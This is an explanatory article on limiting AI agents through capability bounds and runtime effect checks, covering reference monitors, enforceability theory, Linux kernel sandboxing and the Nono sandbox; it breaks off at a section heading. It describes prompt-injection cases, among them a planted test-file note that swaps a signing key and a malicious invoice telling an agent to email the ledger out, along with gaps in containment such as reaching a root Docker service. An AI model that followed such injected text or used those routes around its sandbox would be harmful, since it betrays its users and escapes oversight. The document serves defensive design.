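# Capability bounds and runtime effect checks in agent permission systems

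## What are capability bounds and runtime effect checks?

Capability bounds and runtime effect checks are two ways to limit what an AI agent can do to the systems around it. An agent here is a language model that works on a task by requesting operations on outside systems, such as reading a file, running a command or paying a bill. A capability bound, set before a program runs, is an upper limit on the effects the program can ever get permission to cause. A runtime effect check happens when the program requests an operation. A trusted component examines the operation and its arguments, then decides whether to carry it out.

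Both ideas date from the time-sharing computers of the 1960s and 1970s, which ran many users' programs at once. Operators needed to keep each user's programs away from other users' files. Agent researchers have returned to these ideas because neither depends on the controlled program behaving well. If the software enforcing the limits is correct, they hold even when a model is careless or an attacker has taken it over.

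### From model output to effects

A language model only produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes this cycle for coding agents, which edit and test software. The model reads its context, which is the transcript of all messages so far, and emits a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and gives concrete arguments for it. The harness runs the operation and appends the result to the context, which the model reads before emitting its next call. Because the harness is the part that acts on the outside world, it is the natural place to limit what the agent can do.

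The limits apply to effects. An effect is an action that changes something outside the program or discloses information outside it, such as a file write, a payment or a network message.

An agent that handles supplier invoices for a small company might read each invoice from a folder, write an entry into a ledger folder, and pay the supplier through a tool connected to the company's bank. For a single invoice, the model might emit three tool calls, the last of which specifies the pay operation, an account number, and an amount. The read call changes nothing outside the agent, but a later call can send out whatever the read brought into the context. Bouras and colleagues require permission for file reads as well as for writes and shell commands.

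### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Most operating systems base a program's permissions on the account it runs under. If a bookkeeper starts an invoice-paying agent from her own account, the agent can do whatever she can, including things unrelated to paying invoices, such as sending mail in her name, opening the payroll, or deleting last year's ledger. This kind of permission is called ambient authority because the program gets it from its surroundings rather than from someone granting it for the task.

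Authority is the set of effects that a program can cause, and it can be wider than the program's direct permissions. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) illustrates this with the Unix password file. An ordinary user has no permission to change that file, but she can run a command that has that permission and use it to change her own password. She therefore has authority over her own entry in the file. Likewise, a list of an agent's direct permissions will understate what it can do through its tools.

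Excess authority is more dangerous because of prompt injection, in which text the agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system that uses a compiler to check the code a model writes, distinguishes direct injection, which arrives in a hostile user prompt, from indirect injection, which arrives in a tool result, file or web page.

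Bouras and colleagues give an example of the indirect kind. A developer asks a coding agent to repair failing tests. An attacker has altered one of the test files so that it prints an official-looking note that a signing key has changed and that the agent should put the new key into a certain source file. The new key belongs to the attacker, who can then forge login tokens. The request contains no suspicious command, and a coding agent might well edit that source file. In their experiments with such planted instructions, the harmful action went through in 33 to 47 of the 75 runs under each of three baseline arrangements, in which the agents either had ambient authority or shared one global policy. They also cite a recorded flaw in the Cursor code editor that let an attacker run code remotely through injected text.

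An attacker can reach the invoice agent just by sending it an invoice. One malicious invoice might contain an instruction to email the ledger to an outside address. Another might contain no instructions, only a request for 9,000 euros, payable to an account the company has never paid before.

Security researchers call the underlying fault the confused deputy, after Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a nearly true story about the timesharing company Tymshare. The company's compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operators gave it a licence to write files there. The same directory held the billing records. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because it had the licence.

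Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found each one inadequate. The compiler could refuse to write to that particular file name, but the directory held other sensitive files and more would be added. It could refuse to write to the whole directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. Exceptions accumulated until the rule for opening a file needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from both the operators and the customer, and could not specify which authority a given write should use.

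An agent with ambient authority has the same structure. The harness holds the user's privileges, but the model chooses the names those privileges act on, after reading text from strangers. One response is to make the model harder to fool, by training it to distrust instructions in documents or by running a classifier over incoming text. Bouras and colleagues object that such defences still rely on a probabilistic judgement about whether text is an instruction. Zhao and colleagues regard influence on the model as unavoidable once untrusted text reaches the prompt, so they restrict what that influence can achieve instead. Capability bounds and effect checks take this second approach.

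### Capabilities and the idea of a bound

Hardy's remedy was to use capabilities instead of file names. The operators would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it one for the output file. The compiler would use each capability to write to the corresponding file. A customer who had no capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler.

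A capability is an unforgeable value that lets its holder cause a particular effect. (The word does not refer here to a model's skill.) Saltzer and Schroeder called it "an unforgeable ticket" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They contrasted list-oriented systems, where each object has a list of the users who may access it, with ticket-oriented systems, where each user holds a ticket for each object they may access. Habitat Chronicles traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. In their design, every running computation had a list of capabilities, each of which pointed to one object and specified its permitted uses.

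Unlike a name, a capability cannot be forged, so it can both identify a resource and prove the holder's right to it. A file's path can only identify the file, because anyone can type it.

Later work combined this idea with object-oriented programming, in which a program consists of objects that act on one another through references. In the object-capability model, the reference is the capability. Zhao and colleagues state that code can perform an effect only while it holds a reference to the corresponding value. They distinguish this from another use of "capabilities" in operating systems, for privilege bits attached to a whole process. Habitat Chronicles lists three ways for an object to obtain a reference to another object. It can create that object, receive the reference from an object that already holds references to both, or start with a reference supplied by its creator.

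We can use these rules to work out in advance the most references a program could ever hold. If a program starts without a reference to a mail service, cannot make one, and has no contact with any object that would pass one along, it will never send mail, whatever its code contains and whatever text it reads. A capability bound states such a limit explicitly.

Holders can also pass on less access than they have, which is called attenuation. A program with full access to a file system can give another program a read-only reference to one folder. Bouras and colleagues apply the same rule when one agent delegates to another. An agent with write access to a source directory may give a sub-agent write access to one file in it, and the harness drops any request that exceeds the delegating agent's ceiling.

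Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program should operate with only the privileges its job requires. The main benefit is that an error or attack can do less damage. Misuse is also easier to investigate, because fewer programs could have caused it.

They combine this with what they call fail-safe defaults, meaning that the system refuses access unless some rule grants it. They argue that if a designer makes a mistake in a list of permitted things, it tends to block something legitimate and users complain quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden things lets something through, and nobody may notice for a long time. The forged signing key is an example of this weakness in forbidding, since Bouras and colleagues observe that no deny rule would have flagged it.

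### The reference monitor

A bound that includes the bank's pay operation does not limit whom the agent pays or how much, so something has to examine each payment.

The classical description of such a component comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the United States Air Force, which wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson was concerned about malicious users who could write programs for the machine. Operating systems at the time had more than 100,000 instructions, most of which ran with total privilege, so a flaw almost anywhere could give such a user control. He proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against what the program's user is authorised to use. In agent systems, we call this component the mediator, and we call the rules by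 which it allows or refuses an operation its policy.

Anderson made three demands on any implementation.

- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the mediator, nobody can rely on its decisions.
- It must always be invoked. Anderson applied this to every program, the operating system included.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. He treated this as equivalent to saying that someone could prove it correct.

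The second demand is now usually called complete mediation, which means that every effect must pass through the mediator. Saltzer and Schroeder called it the main foundation of a protection system and extended it to start-up, recovery and maintenance. They were also wary of designs that save time by reusing earlier decisions. If the company removes a supplier from its approved list at noon, a mediator that reuses a decision from that morning will keep allowing payments to that supplier.

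Bouras and colleagues require a point in the agent's harness that can block a tool call before it runs, and they note that a hook that only observes calls is insufficient. Their system keeps permissions outside the model's context, where the model can neither read nor modify them. Its guarantee still depends on a trusted base, the components that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. These include the code that interprets file paths and commands, and the code that keeps each agent's permissions separate. Permitted operations can also do more than their names suggest. For example, a command that runs a project's tests executes whatever code the project contains, but the system checks only the command. It therefore still needs a sandbox underneath it, a confined environment for running processes.

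Capabilities and mediators overlap in practice. Habitat Chronicles describes intermediary objects that limit how often, or until what date, a holder can use a resource. The program that holds such an object treats it as a capability, but the object operates as a small mediator. A bound therefore differs from an effect check mainly in when the decision is made.

### Before the program, before the effect, after the effect

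There are three moments at which someone can act against a harmful effect.

The earliest point for a check is before the program runs. Bounds and any analysis of the program's code belong at this stage. Zhao and colleagues give a small example in which a model has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance as a number. The model writes code that subtracts the 50 and then returns a line of text. The compiler finds the wrong type in the second step and rejects all of the code, so the subtraction never runs and the balance is still 100.

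The effect check comes next, after a running program has requested an operation but before the harness carries it out. A check that refuses an operation prevents it, so a refused payment does not leave the bank. This distinguishes the check from monitoring, such as logging and alarms, even though it also happens at runtime. Unlike a limit set beforehand, the check may come after the program has already done other things. If the invoice agent writes "paid" in the ledger and the mediator then refuses the payment, the ledger is wrong and somebody has to correct it.

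Once a harmful effect has taken place, a system can only detect it. Saltzer and Schroeder call this compromise recording and give the example of a flimsy filing cabinet with a strong padlock. A thief can easily get at the papers, but the damaged cabinet will show that he did. Detection is sometimes enough, as when a military staff learns that an enemy has seen its plan and draws up another. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the method suited computers poorly, because a break-in usually leaves no physical damage and a clever attacker can erase the recorded traces of tampering.

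A system can enforce one policy partly by analyzing the program before it runs and partly by checking it while it runs. If the analysis proves that a rule will hold, the system does not need to check that rule at runtime. A residual monitor is a runtime check that covers only the rules the analysis could not settle.

### The combined rule

A bound and an effect check together give a single condition. Let *B* be the set of operations in the bound, *P* the policy, and *h* the history, meaning the record of effects that have already occurred. For any effect *e*:

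*e* occurs only if the operation of *e* is in *B*, and *P* allows *e* given *h*.

The condition is "only if" because an effect that satisfies both parts may still fail to occur, for example when the bank's server is down. Membership of *B* depends only on the kind of operation, and nothing that happens during the run can add to the set. The decision under *P* can depend on the arguments, such as the payee and the amount, and on everything the program has done so far.

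The system of Bouras and colleagues comes close to this rule. Before the agent reads any file contents, the system sets an upper limit on permissions based on the user's request and the project's file names. It then checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it. Each permission pairs a type of effect with a test on the arguments, such as whether a path lies inside a given folder. The test does not use the history, so it could not express a daily spending limit. The permissions are called capabilities, but Bouras and colleagues class the design as a reference monitor because the model still refers to files by name and the harness looks the name up in a table.

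For the invoice agent, the bound contains three operations: reading from the invoice folder, writing to the ledger folder, and paying through the bank tool. The policy permits a payment only if the payee is on the company's approved list and the day's payments, including this one, total at most 10,000 euros.

If the model follows the instruction planted in the invoice and issues a call to email the ledger out, the call fails at the capability bound because sending mail is not one of the three permitted operations. The mediator does not need to check the policy, and no part of the system has to detect that the text is an attack.

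The invoice for 9,000 euros to a new account gets past the capability bound, because the agent needs to make payments to do its job. If the agent has paid nothing else that day, the amount is also within the daily limit. The runtime check fails because the payee is not on the approved list, so the harness never sends the request to the bank. If the payee were approved, the decision would depend on the agent's earlier payments that day. The 9,000 euros would go through if there were none, but would be refused if the agent had already paid out 2,000. An approved supplier who adds a few hundred euros to a genuine bill will usually pass both parts of the rule, because neither covers what the company ordered.

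## What can each kind of limit guarantee in principle?

Before a program runs, an analysis can examine its text but not the input it will receive. A mediator works while the program runs and can use only the steps taken so far. Computer scientists have proved which rules each method can enforce with the information it has, and these results hold however well the software is built.

### Predicting what a program will do

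Suppose the invoice agent works by writing short programs, which the harness analyses before running them. No analysis can work out, for every program, exactly which effects it can cause. Suppose *Q* is any program that sends no mail, and a line that sends mail is added to its end. The new program sends mail only if *Q* finishes, so an analysis that could always tell whether the new program sends mail could also tell whether *Q* finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for all programs. Rice's theorem extends the result to every question about what programs compute, rather than how they are written, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

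Let *E*(*p*) be the set of effects a program *p* can cause, and *A*(*p*) the set an analysis reports. The analysis never misses an effect if *E*(*p*) ⊆ *A*(*p*) for every *p*. The argument above shows that an analysis that always finishes cannot have *A*(*p*) = *E*(*p*) for every *p*. If it never misses an effect, it must therefore over-approximate, meaning that for at least some programs it reports effects that cannot occur. For example, a script might contain a line that emails the bookkeeper if an invoice has fewer than zero pages. A simple analysis would report mail as a possible effect, so the harness must either refuse a harmless script or give it permission to send mail.

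Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), state that the policies an analysis can enforce exactly are the decidable properties of programs. "The program finishes within 100 steps" is decidable because a program can read at most 100 input symbols in 100 steps, so an analysis can try every input of that length. "The program eventually finishes" is undecidable, but an analysis could still enforce it conservatively by accepting only programs that finish within 100 steps. It would then reject every program that takes longer to finish.

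A capability bound needs no such prediction, but it depends on whether the program could later get a capability it lacks from another program.

### Whether a right can spread

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied how rights spread in a very general model. Their access matrix has a row for each subject, such as a running process, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object, so a row resembles a list of capabilities. Commands change the matrix. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, runs a fixed series of primitive operations, which can enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. In one example, a command lets a file's owner give another process the right to read it.

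A command leaks a right if it enters that right into a cell of the access matrix that did not already contain it. "Protection in Operating Systems" asks whether, from a given starting matrix, any sequence of commands leaks a given right. Many leaks are legitimate because owners share files on purpose, so the paper suggests removing trusted subjects from the matrix before asking this question.

They proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every system and every starting matrix. Their proof uses rights to simulate a Turing machine, a minimal model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell. Another right marks which cell the machine is reading and what state it is in. The commands move and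 replace these rights to match each step of the machine. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can predict this for every machine. The same method gives one fixed set of commands for which no algorithm can answer the question for every starting matrix.

Restricting the commands is of limited help. If no command can create subjects or objects, the problem is decidable, but Harrison and colleagues showed that it is complete for polynomial space, so solving it probably takes exponential time. The problem is also decidable if each command performs only one primitive operation, but they considered such systems too restricted to be interesting. Forbidding deletion leaves the problem undecidable, according to *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides.

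In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li (2006) found two errors in the 1976 paper, neither of which affects its main theorem. One was in the proof about single-operation commands, which assumed that deletions could be ignored. Deletions can matter because, under the 1976 definition, a right has leaked if one command deletes it and another re-enters it. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof and showed that the general problem remains undecidable under a more natural definition, in which a right leaks if it can appear in a cell that lacked it at the start.

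The take-grant model, which Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in 1976, shows that fixing the rules in advance can let a designer decide security efficiently. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, reports that the time needed grows only linearly with the system's size. A party with a "take" right over another can take any right the other has, and a party with a "grant" right can give the other any right of its own. Parties can also create new parties and give up rights. If all parties are active and willing to cooperate, a right can reach a party exactly when a chain of take and grant rights, pointing in either direction, connects that party to one that holds the right. If the invoice agent can take rights from a helper script that holds a mail capability, the agent's bound has to include mail.

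The 1976 theorem therefore does not rule out proving a bound for a particular system. Harrison and colleagues compare it with a result about grammars. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, yet people have proved that the grammars of particular programming languages are not. The object-capability rules give such a bound. It may be larger than necessary, because it assumes that objects pass on every reference they can, but it will not miss anything.

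### What a monitor can enforce

A mediator can wait until the program requests an operation, so it does not have to predict whether the program ever will. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out what monitors can achieve if they watch the steps of a single run and stop the program when its next step would violate the policy. These monitors have no information about later steps or about other possible runs of the program.

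Let Π be the set of all runs a program can produce. A policy is a condition on Π. A monitor of this kind can enforce the policy only if there is a test *T* on single runs with three properties:

1. The policy holds for Π exactly when *T* accepts every run in Π.
2. If *T* rejects a finite run, it rejects every longer run that begins the same way.
3. If *T* rejects a run, it already rejects some finite beginning of that run.

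The second condition is needed because the program might stop before later steps correct a bad beginning, so the monitor cannot let the bad beginning pass. Policies that meet all three conditions are called safety properties. Informally, a safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, where any violation would occur at an identifiable step.

Access control is a safety property because it requires that something bad, a forbidden operation, never happens. A requirement that something good eventually happens, such as "the agent eventually pays every approved invoice", is a liveness property. No finite run can break this rule, because however long the agent has delayed, it could still pay at the next step. Schneider gives the example of a seller whose customer has paid. A monitor can block everything the seller might do except serve that customer, but it cannot make the seller act.

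McCann (2026), in *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures*, proves a related result for a formal model of AI workflows, with proofs checked by computer. A wrapper checks every effect the workflow requests. If the wrapper refuses one, the workflow loops silently forever instead of returning a wrong result. If it allows everything, the workflow returns the same results as it would without the wrapper. McCann notes that these theorems are about the model. They apply to a real system only if its runtime implements the wrapper faithfully.

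Monitors also cannot enforce some safety properties, such as a rule that no user may wait more than ten seconds for a resource. The violation happens at a definite moment, but the monitor cannot prevent it because it cannot stop time from passing. Schneider points out that the rule becomes enforceable if the limit is in program steps instead of seconds, because the monitor can stop the program.

Running several monitors together enforces all their policies. A capability bound is also a safety property, in which the bad thing is an operation outside the bound. So if the invoice agent's policy is a safety property, the rule that combines it with the bound is one too.

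### An automaton for the payment total

Schneider describes these policies with security automata. A security automaton has states, including one or more initial states; input symbols; and a transition function that gives the possible next states for each state and symbol. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program. Each step the program is about to take becomes an input symbol. If the automaton has a transition for that symbol from its current state, the monitor allows the step and the automaton makes the transition. Otherwise, the monitor stops the program.

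One of his examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The automaton for this rule has two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" at the first read. The second state has no transition for sending, so the monitor blocks any later attempt to send.

The invoice agent's payment policy needs more states. Let the state *t* be the number of euros paid so far that day, from 0 to 10,000, and assume that all amounts are positive whole euros. The automaton starts at *t* = 0 and has these transitions:

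- For a payment of *a* euros to payee *c*, *t* becomes *t* + *a*, provided that *c* is on the approved list and *t* + *a* ≤ 10,000.
- For a read from the invoice folder or a write to the ledger folder, *t* stays the same.
- At the start of a new day, *t* becomes 0.

Suppose the agent makes payments of 1,500 euros to an approved supplier. Each payment adds 1,500 to the state, which reaches 9,000 after six. A seventh would take it to 10,500, which is not a state, so the automaton has no transition for it and the mediator refuses the payment. The mediator would still allow a payment of 1,000 euros.

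Schneider's monitors stop the whole program, while an agent's harness would usually refuse the call and let the model continue. He shows that monitors can enforce the same policies if they are allowed to notify the program instead of stopping it. Memory is rarely a problem either. A security automaton can in theory have infinitely many states, but this one has 10,001 states, and the mediator only needs to store one number.

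Without that number, the policy is impossible to enforce. The seven requests are identical, with the same operation, payee and amount. A rule based only on the current request must therefore either refuse all seven or allow them all, in which case the supplier receives 10,500 euros.

Lowering the limit on each payment does not help, because enough payments of any allowed amount will add up to more than 10,000 euros. A memoryless rule can guarantee that the total stays within the limit only by forbidding all payments. A capability bound that either includes or excludes the pay operation has the same problem. A capability could enforce the total only if it kept count, for example by ceasing to work once the holder had spent a fixed sum.

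In *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, Fong (2004) studied monitors with limited memory. According to Hamlen and colleagues' summary of his results, policies that only forbid a fixed set of events need no memory and form the weakest class. Some stronger monitors remember which events have occurred, but not how often or in what order. Such a monitor could distinguish the first payment of 1,500 euros from the second, but not the second from the seventh if nothing else happened in between, so it would have to allow either one payment or all seven.

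### Why secrecy depends on other runs

Suppose the agent reads invoices from two competing suppliers and then pays the first, with "4417" in the payment's reference field. Whether that number reveals anything about the second supplier's prices depends on what the agent would have written if those prices had been different, and the run does not contain that information.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a trace property as a set of runs, which a program satisfies if all of its runs belong to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, so it can accept or reject a program's runs as a collection. One example is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs have no effect on what the public can observe. In one version, for each of a program's runs, the program must also have a run with no secret inputs and the same public events.

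A monitor that looks only at single runs cannot exactly enforce the policy that a program's possible outputs must not depend on a secret bit. For example, one program outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit, choosing among the three at random. It can output either 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the policy. A second program always outputs the secret bit, which violates the policy. Every run of the second program is also a possible run of the first, so any test that accepts each of the first program's runs will also accept all of the second's.

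A monitor can still protect a secret by enforcing a stricter rule that is a safety property, such as the rule against sending after reading. If a program cannot send anything once it has read a file, its messages cannot depend on what the file contained. But the rule also blocks messages unrelated to the file. Schneider notes the extreme case, a policy that permits no runs and therefore allows no violations.

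The rule would be almost that extreme for the invoice agent. A payment sends information to the bank and the supplier, so the agent could read an invoice but never pay it. A looser rule might require the reference field to match the supplier's own invoice number, which would stop the agent from putting a competitor's price there, although the timing of the payment could still carry information. Schneider also warns that the stricter rule works only if its definition of "send" covers every way a program can send a message, even obscure ones. An analysis before the run can consider many possible runs at once, as type systems for secrecy do.

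### Changing the run or the program

Edit automata, introduced by Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, can stop a program, suppress its actions or insert new ones. As Hamlen and colleagues describe them, they must turn unacceptable runs into acceptable ones and keep acceptable runs equivalent to the originals.

Edit automata can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. Suppose the invoice agent must either pay an invoice and record the payment in the ledger, or do neither. A monitor that can only stop the agent cannot enforce this, because the agent might take one action and stop before the other. An edit automaton can hold back the first action until the agent requests the second, and then carry out both. If the second request never comes, or the policy forbids it, the automaton drops the first action.

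If every run is sure to end, an edit automaton can in theory enforce any computable policy by holding back all actions until the end, then replaying or discarding them. This would not work for most agents, because the model usually needs the result of one tool call to choose the next. For example, the harness can delay a ledger entry, but if it delays reading the invoice, the model doesn't know how much to pay.

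Another option is to rewrite the program before running it. Hamlen and colleagues require that the rewritten program always satisfy the policy, and that it be equivalent to the original if the original already satisfied the policy. In their example, a directory contains a file whose existence must stay secret, and a program satisfies the policy if it behaves exactly as it would without the file. No monitor can enforce this policy, because it involves comparing two runs that may take different numbers of steps. A rewriter can enforce it by changing every request for the directory's contents so that the result leaves out the secret file, without having to work out whether the original program would have violated the policy.

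The table below gives four of their examples. "No" means that a method cannot enforce the policy exactly for all programs, although it may be able to enforce a stricter one.

| Policy | Analysis before the run | Monitor | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program finishes within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The program never writes to the disk's boot sector | No | Yes | Yes |
| The program behaves as if the secret file did not exist | No | No | Yes |
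| The program finishes on at least one input | No | No | No |

In their model, a monitor can enforce every policy that an analysis can, because it can run the analysis as soon as the program loads. This assumes that both have the same information, but an analysis of the source code may have information that a monitor of the compiled program lacks. A monitor also slows the program down, unlike an analysis done beforehand.

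Hamlen and colleagues also corrected the earlier theory of monitors. The three conditions above, plus the requirement that a computer can evaluate the test on any finite run, describe the co-recursively enumerable policies, which are those whose violations a procedure can always find in finite time. Monitors cannot enforce all of these policies, although Schneider's conditions had seemed to imply that they could, because a monitor sometimes detects a violation too late to prevent it.

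In their example, a service lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. A program announces that it has finished, so the service lends the resource to a second program, and then the first uses it again. The monitor can detect the violation at that point, but both programs already have access. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine at the announcement whether the first program would ever use the resource again, which is undecidable. They conclude that monitors can enforce only the co-recursively enumerable policies that a rewriter could also enforce.

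An agent that has the password to a bank account can likewise keep using the account after it reports that it has finished. If the agent can reach the bank only through the mediator, the mediator can refuse any payment after the report.

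## How can a program be limited before it runs?

A harness can fix in advance what a program may do, which works for any program, even one whose source code is unavailable. It can also analyse the source code and run the program only if the analysis proves that the program stays within the limits. This requires the source code, but it can control where the program sends a piece of data as well as which operations it performs.

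### Manifests and kernel limits

A permission manifest is a file that comes with a program and lists the permissions the program may hold. Every Android app has one. If an app's manifest does not list the camera, the app cannot use the camera or ask the user for access to it. Listing a permission does not always grant it, because since 2015 Android has asked the user about sensitive permissions while the app is running. The manifest is a capability bound because it limits which permissions the user can grant. A manifest for the invoice agent would list its three operations.

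On Linux, the natural place to enforce the manifest is the kernel, the core of the operating system, because programs can reach files, devices and the network only by sending it requests, known as system calls.

One kernel limit, the bounding set, restricts which administrator rights a process can gain by starting a program. Linux divides the powers of the administrator account, root, into about 40 privilege bits, such as the right to set the clock or to mount a disk. These bits are the process-wide "capabilities" mentioned earlier, and a program file can carry some of them. Leaving aside some rules about inherited bits, a process with bounding set *X* that starts a program file with bits *F* gains only the bits in both sets, *F* ∩ *X*. If *X* lacks the bit for mounting disks, the process can still start the system's mount program, but the mounting fails.

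This does little to confine the invoice agent, because the bookkeeper has an ordinary account and needs no privilege bits to send mail or delete her own ledger.

Seccomp limits system calls of every kind. The harness installs a small filter, which the kernel runs on each later call. The filter uses the call's number and arguments to determine whether the kernel carries out the call, returns an error or kills the process. A filter could block every call that opens a network connection. It could not confine the agent to the invoice folder, because a call to open a file contains only the memory address of the file's name, and the filter cannot read the name stored there. The filter also keeps no record of earlier calls, so it could not enforce a daily total.

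Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, lets a program restrict itself to particular folders. The program lists the kinds of access the kernel should refuse, such as reading and writing files, adds exceptions for certain folders, and applies these rules to itself. This does not require administrator rights. HackerNoon's *The Kernel Is Where Sovereignty Lives* dates Landlock's arrival in Linux to June 2021 and quotes the kernel documentation, which describes Landlock as a way to restrict "ambient rights" such as access to the whole file system.

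The kernel enforces all these limits by checking requests as the program makes them, but they still count as bounds because nothing in the run can widen them.

### Giving up permissions for good

The bounding set, seccomp and Landlock share a rule: a process may give up permissions but cannot regain them. Let *B*₀ be the permissions a process starts with, and let *R*ᵢ be the permissions that its *i*-th restriction leaves in place. Then

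*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *R*ᵢ

so the set can only shrink. With seccomp, for example, the kernel runs every filter the process has installed and applies the strictest result. A process that starts another passes on its current limits.

The harness can therefore apply the limits before the model reads its first invoice. If a malicious invoice later takes over the agent, any new filters the agent installs can only tighten its limits.

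A restricted process could otherwise escape its limits by starting a more privileged program, such as the password-changing command described earlier. Linux prevents this with a flag called "no new privileges", which stops a process and its descendants from gaining rights through the program files they start. An ordinary process must set the flag before it uses seccomp or Landlock. The flag also prevents an attack that uses the restriction itself. Some programs start with root's rights and give them up before running a user's commands. A malicious seccomp filter could make that step appear to succeed without doing anything, so the program would run the user's commands as root.

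The rule covers a process and its descendants, but not services that were already running. Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, usually has a background service that runs as root. An agent that can contact this service can ask it to start a container with access to the whole disk. The bound must therefore include whatever the agent can get other services to do, as it did for the helper script with a mail capability.

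### Nono, a sandbox for agents

Nono is an open-source sandbox that applies this rule to AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *Nono*, it comes from nolabs and uses Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt, a similar mechanism, on macOS.

According to Nono's documentation, a program confines itself by building a list of paths, marking each one for reading, writing or executing, and applying the list. It cannot undo this step, and the processes it starts have the same limits. The documentation for Nono's first library version notes that the list begins empty, so the caller must add even the system folders that hold ordinary commands. For the invoice agent, the harness would add those system folders, along with the invoice folder for reading and the ledger folder for writing. The kernel would then block the agent from opening the payroll, regardless of any instructions in an invoice.

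Network access is harder to confine this way. Landlock has covered ordinary internet connections only since Linux 6.7, according to the documentation of an early Nono release, and its rules specify port numbers instead of hosts. It could allow encrypted web traffic to every host, but couldn't restrict that traffic to the bank. Nono uses a separate proxy component to filter traffic by host.

Nono also keeps passwords and keys away from the agent. The bank tool needs a credential to log in, and an agent that could read the credential might leak it. According to Help Net Security, Nono gives the tool a placeholder instead. The tool sends its request with the placeholder, and a trusted proxy outside the sandbox adds the real credential, but only if the request is for an approved service. An attacker who obtained the placeholder could not use it elsewhere, but he could still profit if the agent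 sent the bank a well-formed request to pay him, because the proxy would add the credential. Nono also gives each tool call its own file and network limits, which end when the call does.

A limit that never widens can be awkward for long jobs. The programme of Background Agents (2026), where Parkinson demonstrated Nono, calls static permissions "too blunt for real work" because agents sometimes need more access partway through, and it mentions requests for more access through the chat service Slack. Nono's library includes a supervisor for what it calls runtime capability expansion. The confined process cannot widen its own limits, so the extra access has to come from outside the sandbox. On Linux, an outside process can open a file and pass the open file to the agent, because Landlock checks file permissions at opening. With such a supervisor, the bound is everything the kernel allows plus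 everything the supervisor might approve. NVIDIA's agent sandbox, NemoClaw, instead locks some of its controls when it creates the sandbox, and operators can change them only by restarting the sandbox.

According to Nono's documentation, the sandbox makes unauthorised operations "structurally impossible". This is true only if the kernel and Nono's code are correct. Version 0.3.0 of Nono carried a warning that it had not had a comprehensive security audit.

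### From effect systems to capture checking

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a private file and then contacts the company hosting its language model. A sandbox that checks only files and network destinations will not detect whether the message contains the file's contents. The earlier rule against sending after reading would prevent the leak, but this agent needs both operations to work. To allow both without the leak, the harness must track what happens to data inside the program.

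Programming languages already use types to prove facts about code before it runs. A type system assigns each expression a type, such as number or text, and the compiler rejects code that uses a value in a way its type does not allow. An effect system, as Lucassen and Gifford described in 1988, also assigns each expression a set of effects that running it might cause. If one step may cause the effects *ε*₁ and the next *ε*₂, the two together may cause *ε*₁ ∪ *ε*₂. The compiler also takes the union for the two branches of an "if", since it usually cannot tell which one will run. An effect system therefore over-approximates, like the simple analysis described earlier.

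Defining a function causes no effects, but calling it may, so an effect system records a function's possible effects in its type. This becomes cumbersome when functions take other functions as arguments. A function that applies an operation to every item in a list has whatever effects that operation has, so its type needs a variable to stand for them. Such variables can spread through a large program.

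Capture checking is an experimental feature of the programming language Scala 3. The compiler adds to a function's type a list of the capabilities the function can use, called the capture set. If code can cause an effect only through a capability, this list also limits the function's effects.

| Type | Values it covers |
|---|---|
| `T` | Values of type `T` that hold no capabilities |
| `T^{a, b}` | Values of type `T` that hold at most `a` and `b` |
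| `T^` | Values of type `T` that may hold any capabilities |
| `A -> B` | Functions from `A` to `B` that hold no capabilities |
| `A ->{a} B` | Functions from `A` to `B` that hold at most `a` |
| `A => B` | Functions from `A` to `B` that may hold any capabilities |

A function that holds no capabilities is pure, meaning it can calculate a result from its argument but cannot write a file, send a message or print anything. If `f` is a capability for a file, a function that writes its text argument to that file has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where `Unit` means that the function returns no useful value. The compiler can infer this type from the function's body.

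The compiler then compares capture sets, accepting a value with capture set *C* where the code expects *D* if *D* accounts for every capability in *C*. Leaving aside a rule for parts of objects, *D* accounts for a capability if it contains that capability or accounts for everything the capability was made from. Scala's *Capture Checking Basics* uses the example of a logger built from a file-system capability `fs`. Code that allows `fs` will also accept a function that uses the logger, but code that requires a pure function will reject it.

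### How TACIT checks an agent's code

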